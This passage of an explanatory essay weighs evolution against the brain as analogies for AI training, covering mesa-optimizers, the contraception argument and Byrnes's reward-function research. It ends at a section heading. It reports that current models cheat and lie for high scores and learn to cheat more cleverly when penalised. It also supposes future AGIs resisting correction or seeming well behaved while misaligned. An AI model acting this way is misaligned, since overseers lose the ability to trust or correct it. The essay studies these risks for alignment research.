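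A reader of Pope's essay later asked whether long chains of thought, the text models write while working on hard problems, make the comparison with evolution more apt. A model now does a lot of work between weight updates, somewhat as an animal learns a lot between generations. Another reader replied that training can act on the content of the reasoning as well as its result, and that the model keeps its weights when a chain ends. Even GRPO, which in its basic form scores only the final answer, changes the probability of every token that led to that answer, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes.

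### Solutions with few steps in a row

1a3orn next compares the kinds of solution that each process finds. Some calculations consist of **serial steps**, each of which needs the result of the one before. A network with 100 layers can do only about 100 layers' worth of serial steps per token, however many weights it has, so anything it learns to do within one token must fit within that limit.

A mutation changes a protein, which changes how a brain grows, which changes what the animal does for the rest of its life. 1a3orn suggested that a mutation leading to ten million serial steps would be fine for evolution if it used little energy. Calculating a gradient through the whole chain, from the protein to the animal's reproductive success, would be hopeless. A change that is simple for evolution may therefore be extremely complicated for gradient descent, and vice versa.

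This matters because alignment researchers worry about **mesa-optimizers**, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the goal their developers intended. The standard example is humans, produced by evolution. But such a search takes many serial steps, because the system has to propose an option, evaluate it, revise it and repeat. If gradient descent favours short circuits, evolution's having produced creatures that plan is weak evidence that training will produce networks that plan. 1a3orn thought that much of the effort to find mesa-optimizers was directed at the wrong place.

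*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* likewise argues that looping search algorithms should be hard for gradient descent to find. Its author at first thought a research paper had refuted this by showing that a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had learned to run a variant of gradient descent internally. The author later decided the result did not threaten the argument, because it involved a simplified one-layer network trained on very particular problems.

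Brains only partly fit the pattern. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, and people can recognize a face in a fraction of a second, so rapid perception probably uses no more than about a hundred serial steps. But the brain is full of loops, and a person can think about a problem for an hour. Sourbut said serial depth only weakly favoured the brain comparison.

The argument has also weakened since 1a3orn made it in 2023. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, write long chains of thought and read back each token. If a network with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, up to a million layers' worth of steps can depend on one another. A commenter on *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* pointed out that anyone reassured by the serial-step argument should regard o1 and similar models as particularly dangerous. But the steps still pass through written tokens,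 which carry far less information than the network's internal activity and which people can often read, so a search might take place mostly in the text and not inside the network. Sourbut had suggested in the original discussion that he would not look first inside a network's weights for this sort of search, and that it would more likely need **scaffolding** (software built around the model).

### Methods that engineers took from the brain

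1a3orn also argued that if brains and neural networks work in similar ways, knowledge of one should help people improve the other, and noted that in several cases it has.

The clearest example of deep learning borrowing from the brain is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field, and other cells that respond to an edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network based on this arrangement around 1980, and later researchers trained similar networks with backpropagation.

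Experience replay, in which a system such as DQN trains repeatedly on stored experience, resembles activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Groups of hippocampal cells that were active while a rat explored become active again when it sleeps. This case is less clear, because Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, before most of the evidence from groups of cells appeared. 1a3orn's other examples were the use of randomness to make networks harder to fool and interventions that impair learning in brains and networks in similar ways.

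By contrast, 1a3orn knew of no case in which an idea from evolution had advanced deep learning but allowed that there might be some, and there are a few. DeepMind trained its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar with a changing population of competing agents. In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find reinforcement learning algorithms. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning. But it produced a learning rule that other systems then used to learn, so it also fits 1a3orn's claim that evolution produces the settings for minds and not the minds themselves.

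Some similarities arose without researchers deliberately copying the brain. In his response to Yudkowsky, Pope argues that researchers who only wanted something that worked well on language arrived at a learning process much like the brain's, because few processes work well. In both, he says, most of the learning comes from predicting what will happen next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. 1a3orn was most impressed by hypotheses about the brain that were proposed before transformers existed and later seemed to describe transformers well.

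1a3orn cited this record in reply to a commenter who had listed parallels between evolution and deep learning, such as that a network trained on a second task often loses its ability at the first, much as species lose structures that a new environment makes useless. 1a3orn objected that fitting an analogy to facts already known is questionable evidence for it, and that a good analogy should help people predict something new. The commenter replied that some of the parallels could still be sound and point to further ones. The commenter also doubted that counting inventions is a fair test, because a general fact about learning, unlike a new network design, usually doesn't make a publishable paper. The comparison with evolution might therefore predict general facts well and still inspire very few methods. 1a3orn's standard is reasonable, but convolutional networks and experience replay only show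 that the brain comparison meets it for questions about how to make a network learn well. They don't test whether the comparison can predict which goals a network will acquire.

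## The case for evolution as a guide

The best-known argument from evolution is about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares presented it to a wide audience in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter warns against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs.

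### The argument from contraception

Selection for spreading genes produced human brains. Yet when contraception became available, a great many people deliberately used it to have sex without having children. Most people want sex and many want some children, but hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible, and few men are eager to donate to sperm banks to have more.

Selection keeps whichever drives led to enough surviving children under the conditions of the time. A desire for sex did this about as well as a desire for descendants would have, and while the two led to the same behaviour, selection could not favour one over the other. They began to lead to different behaviour only when people became clever enough to change their conditions.

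Training also acts on results, because it scores what a model does on the training data. Several goals could lead to the same high scores, and training alone may not determine which one the model acquires. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difference to show once an AI is capable enough to have options it never had in training. They don't expect greater understanding to help, since people now know what natural selection favoured and still use contraception.

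The book also imagines aliens who study early humans and try to guess what their descendants will eat. The aliens would be unlikely to guess ice cream, or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Zack M. Davis (2024) disputes this in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Simplicia thinks competent aliens could have foreseen that humans with technology would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies.

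Both could be right, since sugar is easier to predict than sucralose. The disagreement is then about how much detail developers need to get right, which nobody has measured. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future might require 100 bits of information about an AI's goals, enough to single out one possibility in about 10³⁰. Simplicia suspects that a much larger share of the possibilities would be acceptable and that a decent approximation of human values would preserve most of what matters.

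Contraception shows that selecting for something can produce a mind that doesn't want it, though a single case can't show how often this happens. The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts the analogy with evolution as a way to explain that training may not carry over to new conditions, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. Drawing further conclusions from the analogy requires knowing how closely natural selection resembles gradient descent.

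### Selection as approximate gradient ascent

Suppose a list of parameters θ describes an organism. Its offspring have parameters θ + ε, where ε is a random mutation that is equally likely to go in any direction and has variance σ² in each parameter. Let f be fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring. If each variant contributes to the next generation in proportion to its fitness, the average parameters change by

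Δθ = E[ε f(θ + ε)] / E[f(θ + ε)]

where E means the average over all the mutations. When mutations are small, fitness changes almost in a straight line, so f(θ + ε) is about f(θ) + ε·∇f(θ). The f(θ) part contributes nothing to the numerator, because mutations in opposite directions cancel. The rest averages to σ²∇f(θ), and dividing by f(θ) gives

Δθ ≈ σ²∇f(θ)/f(θ) = σ²∇log f(θ)

This is a step along the gradient of log fitness, with σ² as the learning rate. It is ascent rather than descent only because selection raises fitness while training lowers a loss.

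For example, suppose that half of a lizard's offspring have legs 0.1 cm longer than their parent's and half have legs 0.1 cm shorter, so the variance is 0.01. The long-legged lizards leave 2.1 offspring on average and the short-legged ones 1.9, so average fitness is 2 and fitness rises by 1 per centimetre of leg length. The formula gives a change in average leg length of 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 cm. Counting lizards gives the same answer. In the next generation, 52.5 percent descend from long-legged parents and 47.5 percent from short-legged ones, so the average rises by 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005 cm without any lizard calculating a gradient.

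Biologists have a version of this for whole populations. Russell Lande published it in 1979:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in the population and W̄ is average fitness. The matrix G records how much heritable variation each trait has and how far traits vary together. If all traits vary independently and equally, G just multiplies the gradient by σ², as before. Otherwise it also changes the gradient's direction, so selection can change a trait that doesn't affect fitness if it varies with one that does. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.02, and only the first affects fitness, with a slope of 1. The first trait then rises by 0.04 and the second by 0.02. Lande's equation assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that the fitness of a trait doesn't depend on how common it is.

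The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank went further in 2025 and derived a general law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, in which f is now the slope of performance, M rescales the movement, b adds terms such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Natural selection and stochastic gradient descent are both special cases. But the law also covers Bayesian updating, Newton's method and most other learning algorithms, and might well cover a learning brain, so it is a weak reason to single out evolution as the model for AI training.

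### Random steps in a billion dimensions

The formulas describe an average over many mutations, and a single mutation is a very poor guide to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. In n dimensions, the squared cosines between a given direction and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/n. The cosine between a random step and the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, and the step is as likely to point down the slope as up.

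With two parameters, the typical cosine of the angle between a random mutation and the gradient is about 0.7. With a billion, it is about 0.00003, so a mutation that moved the parameters by one metre would carry them about 0.03 millimetres along the gradient and nearly the whole metre sideways. Averaging many mutations, each weighted by its effect on fitness, cancels much of the sideways movement. But getting the average within 45 degrees of the gradient takes roughly a billion mutations, even with perfect measurements of fitness. Backpropagation finds the gradient for a batch of data in one forward and one backward pass.

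The sideways movement may do little harm if most directions hardly affect performance. This could be why researchers have managed to train language models with evolution strategies, which use random mutations. Still, two processes can follow the same slope on average but differ enormously in speed and noise.

### The dispute over equivalence

Sourbut's proof uses a simpler model than Lande's. One parent has two offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Genomes vary continuously, mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in all directions, each genome's fitness stays fixed, and genes never mix. He showed that the expected step then follows the gradient, and concluded that natural selection in this form implements stochastic gradient descent. He also sketched a version in which many mutations spread through an interbreeding population at once.

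Sourbut acknowledges that none of his assumptions is fully true of nature. If mutations favour some directions, the gradient estimate becomes biased. If an animal's fitness depends on what other animals are like, as it does for predators and prey, selection looks less like ordinary training and more like self-play, in which a system learns by competing against copies of itself. The models also leave out how one species splits into two.

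The blogger nostalgebraist objected that this isn't an equivalence. In SGD, the noise comes from estimating the gradient on a sample of data, so it has structure. If two weights each have an average gradient of zero, but every training example pushes both up or both down, SGD will always move them together. In Sourbut's model, mutations change the two weights independently, and selection doesn't favor changes that move them together. The model also leaves open how the size of a step depends on the steepness of the slope.

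nostalgebraist was also unimpressed that the gradient appears in the result. Everything in the model is symmetrical except the fitness function, and very small steps can detect only its slope, so no other direction was available. By that standard, almost every method that improves a system by small local changes would count as gradient descent.

Sourbut replied that a changing set of environments would make some mutations succeed or fail together, much as training examples do. He also pointed out that engineers use many variants of SGD with different step sizes, and doubted that the differences matter for the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist answered that engineers invent variants because the differences matter, and that some variants find solutions with different characteristics even when speed is no concern.

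Calling the two processes equivalent overstates their similarity, but they are related closely enough to support the limited lesson about contraception, which Sourbut says never needed the mathematics. The comparison may not help predict which goals a network will acquire, because that depends on which of many successful solutions the process finds, and nostalgebraist's objections are about this dependence.

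### Pretraining as evolution

If selection on genomes resembles gradient descent on weights, it is natural to match the genome with the weights. Buckman does this, and compares a human life to what happens in the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). His main reason is that several puzzling differences between people and AI disappear under this comparison. A language model needs far more text than a child hears, but the child's ancestors also had a vast amount of experience. Fine-tuning a network on a new skill takes many examples and may wreck an old skill, but a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context, as a person can.

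Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, holds a more guarded version of this view. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in much of that ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also produces a capable starting point for later learning. Karpathy thinks the result is a different kind of intelligence, more like a ghost than an animal, because it comes from imitating human writing rather than from evolution.

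He compares what a model absorbs in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the contents of the context window to working memory. Patel supports this with figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights. It learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.07 bits of storage in the weights per token. While reading its context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than useful knowledge, but they suggest why a model answers questions about a chapter better when the chapter is in its context window.

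Patel's main objection, which is close to Byrnes's view, is that evolution passes on a way of learning rather than much knowledge. Karpathy largely agrees, but he separates the facts that pretraining stores from the circuits it builds for learning and solving problems from context. He would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts, which he suspects make models rely too much on what they remember. On his account, pretraining resembles evolution in building circuits but not in storing facts.

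Patel also suggests that in-context learning is not gradient descent, just as a person's learning isn't evolution. Karpathy is unsure, because in some research small networks apparently learned to run something like gradient descent internally. In-context learning may therefore resemble training, which makes it harder to use their learning rules to match training with evolution and in-context learning with the brain.

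This mapping affects what developers can control. One critic of Pope argues that developers control the equivalent of evolution's generations by choosing the environments, while the model's "lifetime" takes place inside its context, without further changes to the weights. A model working through a long task would then be like a modern human, acting in new conditions on drives formed in earlier ones. The critic adds that people inherit their reward circuits and learn facts afterwards, but pretraining puts facts about the world into the same weights as anything resembling a motive, so developers may find the two harder to separate.

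### Evolution as a source of starting weights

Midler and Vazquez (2026) combine evolution with gradient descent in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Each network in a population starts with inherited weights and then learns a task by gradient descent. The networks that do best after learning become parents, but their offspring inherit the parents' starting weights plus random noise, not the learned weights. Selection can therefore only favour starting weights from which networks learn well.

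Midler and Vazquez first tried this on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 time steps. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which selects weights directly, and gradient descent alone both reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations of the combined process, a newborn network kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one. But its choices between left and right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance.

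A second task required networks to learn the attributes of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Newborn networks again performed badly, even after 4,000 generations of evolution. But when Midler and Vazquez trained them by gradient descent, the networks reached the required accuracy in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The evolved networks also learned to separate all the levels of categories at about the same time, whereas ordinary networks first separate plants from animals and then birds from fish.

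eLife published the paper in August 2026 and assessed its evidence as incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks repeatedly train briefly and receive random noise, without any selection, because it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from selection. The same reviewer thought it implausible for evolution to pass on a full set of precise weights. Another pointed out that earlier researchers had combined evolution with gradient descent in this way. This second reviewer also noted that the results may depend heavily on the number of training passes per generation, since networks got only 100 but needed 148 to succeed afterwards.

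The experiment fits Byrnes's mapping better than Buckman's, because learning within a life is gradient descent on the weights and evolution prepares the network for it. The newborn networks also match Patel's description, since they inherit an aptitude for the task but almost no ability to do it, whereas a pretrained language model is competent from the first token. The experiment gives some support to Karpathy's looser idea that evolution provides a good starting point. That starting point consists of weights, so evolution can do more than set hyperparameters. However, Midler and Vazquez built the division between the two processes into their method, so their results show only that evolution could work this way. The results also have no bearing on the networks' goals.

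### General facts that fit the analogy

In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, alignment researcher Thomas Kwa listed the parallels that 1a3orn criticized. Many of them are straightforward.

| In deep learning | In evolution |
|---|---|
| A network can overfit, doing well on its training data and badly elsewhere | A species can adapt to a narrow niche and do badly outside it |
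| A network trained on a second task often loses its ability at the first | A species in a new environment often loses structures that were useful in the old one |
| Training stalls when small changes to the weights don't affect the loss | Adaptation stalls when the available mutations don't affect fitness |
| Learning works best at a moderate learning rate | Adaptation works best at a moderate mutation rate |
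| Specially designed inputs can fool most networks | Some chemical can poison or sterilize most organisms |
| Training against such inputs makes a network more robust but usually worse at its ordinary task | Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic tend to lose out to others when the antibiotic is absent |

Kwa was less confident about some other parallels. One is that networks sometimes improve suddenly after a long period without visible progress, much as the fossil record shows bursts of change between long periods of stability. Another is that training might produce an inner optimizer, as evolution produced brains. This parallel is the closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

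1a3orn's complaint about fitting parallels after the fact applies especially to learning rates. Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and 1a3orn knew of nothing similar in evolution. Kwa replied that more complex organisms generally have fewer mutations per letter of DNA, so someone clever could have predicted that the learning rate should fall as a network becomes more complex. This explanation also came after the fact, but it suggests testing whether a falling rate helps when the network isn't becoming more complex. Kwa asked if anyone knew whether it does.

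1a3orn thought that sudden changes in evolution and in deep learning were only superficially alike. Bursts of evolution happen because the environment changes, whereas a network can improve suddenly while its task stays the same.

Sourbut accepts that detailed knowledge of deep learning easily overrides an analogy with evolution. He would still use evolution as a starting assumption where such knowledge is missing, as it often is for systems that nobody has built yet. That seems fair for broad warnings such as the one about overfitting. Kwa's firmer parallels provide very little evidence about goals, though, so their success supports the argument from contraception only indirectly.

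### Selective breeding

A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposes selective breeding as a better comparison than natural evolution. AI developers choose the data and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, whereas nobody made these choices for ancestral humans. Dogs are an encouraging example. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

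In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia uses breeding to question the claim that evolution selected humans for only one thing. People say that a farmer who breeds cows for milk is selecting for milk, even though the farmer is also deciding which cows leave descendants and so could be said to select for fitness. By the same standard, natural selection favoured humans who found food, mates and allies, and humans do want those things.

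Doomimir answers with cases where breeding went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia replies that selection worked on the traits being measured, and that a more careful breeder might have foreseen the result. Poultry research supports her. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens by their combined output, and within a few generations deaths fell sharply and egg production rose.

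But Muir could see that hens were dying, and had time to breed more generations. A developer may not notice the equivalent problem in a model that has learned to look well behaved. Doomimir makes this point about language models, saying that training has selected them for seeming good to people.

Simplicia also argues that developers can supervise far more closely than breeders, since they can specify billions of desired outputs. This is true of pretraining, but less true of reinforcement learning that gives a single score to a long answer. Even then, gradients adjust every weight, and they can build abilities from scratch, such as fluent English, which no one could breed into an animal. A breeder depends on existing variation or has to wait for useful mutations.

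Breeding offers no evidence about animals more intelligent than their breeders. Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly friendly as they became smarter than humans. The critic who proposed the comparison is less certain, and describes superintelligent dogs that build a paradise for themselves and replace humanity with owners who love them more.

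## The case for the brain as a guide to another kind of AI

Steven Byrnes also prefers the brain comparison, but he applies it to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He doubts that large language models will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something closer to a new intelligent species than to a very good tool. He expects AGI to arrive when researchers reverse-engineer the brain's main learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. In his 2025 annual review, *My AGI safety research*, he describes the likely result as a variation on actor-critic reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It would be **model-based**, meaning it would learn how the world works and use this knowledge to predict where its options lead before choosing one. He thinks aligning it will be somewhat more like aligning the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s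 than like aligning language models.

One of his reasons is how quickly people learn. A person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, whereas he estimates that teaching a computer to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that evolution had already equipped people to see and move, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads and cars to suit human drivers. These advantages must explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

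### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The **learning subsystem** consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. It can do little at birth and improves with experience. The **steering subsystem** consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and hormones. Genes largely fix how it works. It runs reflexes and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem, such as pain from an injury or pleasure from sugar. In reinforcement learning terms, it contains the brain's reward function.

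"The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", an essay in the magazine Asterisk, supports this view. It argues that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure. The steering subsystem also has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, can react to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is.

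If Byrnes is right, most of the detailed instructions in genes should be for the steering subsystem. The essay cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits his view, but those regions also control breathing and body temperature, so they might need many specialized cells even if genes specified much more of the cortex than Byrnes thinks. Studies of particular circuits provide more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory, for instance, identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company.

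Byrnes and Pope agree that people learn most of what they know, but Byrnes gives much more attention to the small hardwired part of the brain, because it determines what the rest learns to want.

### The long-term predictor

The steering subsystem cannot represent a sweater or a colleague. Alex Turner's puzzle about learned concepts is how people can nonetheless happily climb the stairs to fetch a sweater, or feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. Byrnes proposes a solution in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*.

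He starts with a **short-term predictor**, a group of cells in the striatum or a related area. These cells receive signals from the cortex about what the person is seeing, thinking and planning, and learn to use them to predict the value of another signal, say 0.3 seconds ahead. The prediction goes to a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which passes it on unchanged unless the circuit receives other evidence that overrides it. Either way, dopamine cells carry the result back to the striatum, where synapses change so that later predictions come closer to it.

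Byrnes's example is going upstairs to put on a cozy sweater. The signal is what he calls **valence**, roughly how good the current thought or plan seems. Suppose the plan to fetch the sweater begins with a guess of 0.2, and each correction closes half of the gap between the guess and its target. During the thirty seconds he spends going upstairs, the steering subsystem receives no evidence about whether the plan is good, so it returns the guess of 0.2 as the target. The error is 0, and the guess doesn't change. When he puts on the sweater, the steering subsystem detects warmth and softness and overrides the guess with a 1. The error is now 0.8, and the guess rises to 0.6. The next time he is cold and thinks of the sweater, the guess starts at 0.6, which gives him a stronger motive to keep climbing.

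The learning covers the whole thirty seconds in one step, whereas in the earlier juice example the error had to move back one stage at a time. Byrnes thinks brains can often avoid this stage-by-stage process because the idea of fetching the sweater stays in mind throughout, so the same cells in the cortex are active at the bottom of the stairs and when the pleasure arrives.

When the situation changes without an override, the circuit works like ordinary temporal-difference learning. If he opens the drawer and finds it empty, the guess falls to 0. The steering subsystem passes the 0 on, and it becomes the target for the 0.6 that the cells guessed a moment earlier.

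When a reward arrives, textbook temporal-difference learning adds it to the next value estimate, while Byrnes's circuit replaces the estimate with the reward. In his version, value means the next override the brain expects, rather than the sum of all future rewards. In Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two versions are equivalent. Byrnes favours replacement because he doesn't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. He admits this doesn't settle the question, since either version can imitate the other if the reward can depend on the current value estimate.

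The same circuit might explain how a fear can disappear. The therapist David Burns was afraid of heights as a schoolboy, until a teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder and wait. After about fifteen minutes of terror, the fear suddenly went away and didn't come back. On Byrnes's account, the cells kept predicting danger until the brainstem overrode them because nothing was happening, and this error retrained them. Byrnes calls the explanation "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it.

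He thinks the brain has dozens to hundreds of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. One predicts valence and serves as the critic of an actor-critic system. Others predict goosebumps, stress hormones or tears. The predictors connect learned concepts to inherited responses. The Asterisk essay illustrates this with laughter. A baby laughs when it detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in peekaboo. No gene encodes the concept of a joke, but a predictor that learns which thoughts come before laughter will eventually respond to jokes.

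The evidence for all this is thin. Byrnes worked through the circuit in his head, without simulating it, and in 2024 he rewrote the anatomy after deciding that much of his first version was wrong. He also leaves open whether dopamine carries the correct value or the error. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine cells send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which is at least consistent with each predictor having its own teaching signal.

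### Ev and her humans

1a3orn argued that misalignment looks much less likely once people compare AI to learning within a lifetime instead of to evolution. In the same discussion, Byrnes accepted the new comparison but used it to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

He imagined a designer called Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted to create humans who would spread their genes. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm so that they could come to understand the world. Then she carefully chose their innate drives, making injuries painful and sugar pleasant, especially when they were hungry, and adding an urge to explore. She tested her humans on the savannah, adjusted the design until they did well, and then left them alone.

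Ev would find modern people baffling. Some avoid walking under ladders or believe in astrology. They drink cola and satisfy the urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress their appetite or Adderall to change how they pay attention.

Ev stands for the programmers of a future AGI, and a human life stands for the AGI's training. Unlike natural selection, Ev could think ahead and fully understood her own design, and the learning algorithm worked correctly. Her humans still came to want things that she would have struggled to predict, because they kept learning and inventing new things to want. So someone can reject evolution as a guide to AI, as Byrnes does here, and still expect a trained mind to value odd things that correlate with its rewards.

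The story is less worrying for a language model whose weights stay fixed after release, since most of Ev's surprises came from 100,000 years of further learning without supervision. Developers can also monitor their systems after release and change the rewards, whereas Ev stopped intervening after her tests. But Byrnes expects AGIs to learn continuously and act on their own, and some might resist correction or alter their own drives, as people do with Ozempic. The story doesn't show that the surprises will be catastrophic. Video games are a harmless surprise, and Byrnes needs a separate argument for his belief that an AGI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

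### Designing reward functions

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward function as a field of its own. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it. Yet changing one sign in the code of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, would make it superhuman at losing. Good reward functions are also harder to write than they look. A rule that punishes an AI for misbehaving in practice punishes it for getting caught, because the rule can only take effect when someone or something detects the misbehaviour.

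He expects the developers of brain-like AI to begin with obvious rewards and fix problems as they appear. This will work while the systems are weak enough to switch off. He hopes that by the time it stops working, the developers will have research to consult.

Byrnes's own research has produced two rough plans. In one, developers would directly shape what an AGI wants, for instance by making it want to follow the law. Byrnes worries that such a desire might not survive as the AGI learns new concepts and gains new options. In the other, they would base the reward function on human social instincts, such as compassion and the wish for approval, because at least a few humans turn out wise and kind. Asterisk's essay proposes looking for the relevant circuits by comparing related species with different social instincts. It warns that this could require huge brain-mapping projects and more than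 a few years, and that understanding what steers human brains might not help with steering a superintelligence. In his 2025 review, Byrnes wrote that both plans have severe problems, which might have no solution.

A reader of Byrnes's proposal doubted that any reward function could be enough to make an AI safe. The reward is a single number, a **scalar**, and a capable system that maximizes it will tend to do so in extreme ways. This is a form of **Goodhart's law**, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people or machines optimize for it. The model that learned to write only "yes" is a small example. The reader thought safety would also have to come from pretraining, limits on what the system can do, tools for inspecting its internals, and several objectives instead of one.

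Having several objectives doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because a system that has to choose between them must weigh them somehow. In Byrnes's theory, the brain has many Thought Assessors, but valence guides decisions. If he is right, people can be decent even though something close to a single number guides their decisions. However, no human can optimize very hard. People think slowly and live among others who are about as powerful as they are. Byrnes's greatest worry about copying social instincts is that they might work well only under those conditions, so he and the objector nearly agree on this point.

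Current systems give the objection some support. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes taught models to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. But these are failures of the rewards developers have tried, and Byrnes proposes looking for different ones. He would also count it as a success to prove that no safe reward function exists.

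### The plateau forecast

The Asterisk essay concedes that if language models do scale to AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he predicted that their abilities would instead level off before they could radically change the world. He kept most of his reasons private because he thought that, if correct, they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. So others can judge the forecast mainly by what has happened since.

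In December 2025, Byrnes acknowledged that language models had not levelled off, adding, "But any day now, right?" Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, in the interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, that he believed the impressive reports about coding agents but hadn't installed one.

The hardest result for him came in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goal, work out how each environment behaves and plan its actions, without instructions in words. A model-based agent should be good at these tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap suggests that part of this apparent limit of language models comes from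 how people run them.

Later models have a more mixed record. Zvi (2026) wrote in the November newsletter *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not. About two weeks later, in *AI #197*, Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

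Byrnes reworded his forecast in June 2026. He now regrets the word "plateau" and compares language models to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that a world-changing AI would need. In December, that year's edition of *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) still described the brain's learning algorithm as more powerful than language models.

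This version is much harder to refute, because any ability language models acquire can be counted among the things they were always going to do well. The chess comparison has also become less apt. Stockfish has improved only at chess, while language models have expanded from writing to coding, mathematics and unfamiliar games. The forecast would be easier to test if Byrnes listed the missing abilities in advance. He has named one, founding and running an innovative company, and the Asterisk essay suggests another, learning continuously after training. A language model that could do both would refute most of his forecast.

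Even if AGI needs a new approach, that approach could have a lot in common with language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the main discoveries in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to long chains of thought in 2024, and asks how far back the most recent common ancestor of AGI and language models would be. Byrnes would put it very far back. In 2023, he thought the most likely route to AGI did not involve deep networks at all. But he said the difference matters little for safety, since a deep network could be a model-based reinforcement learner too.

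Developers now use far more reinforcement learning on language models than they did in 2023, when Byrnes dismissed RLHF as a fine-tuning step. One of his readers argues that pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave and reinforcement learning selects among them, with rewards that often depend on another model's interpretation of a written specification. Someone has to choose those rewards, so research on reward functions could be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about where AGI will come from.

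## Evidence that dopamine carries a temporal-difference error

Sourbut said that brains are definitely doing something like temporal-difference learning, and Byrnes's theory of motivation assumes this. Most of the evidence comes from dopamine cells in the midbrain. Researchers first recorded these cells while animals learned to expect rewards. They later switched the cells on and off to see how learning changed, and have recently looked for the circuit that computes the temporal-difference error.

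### Recordings in monkeys
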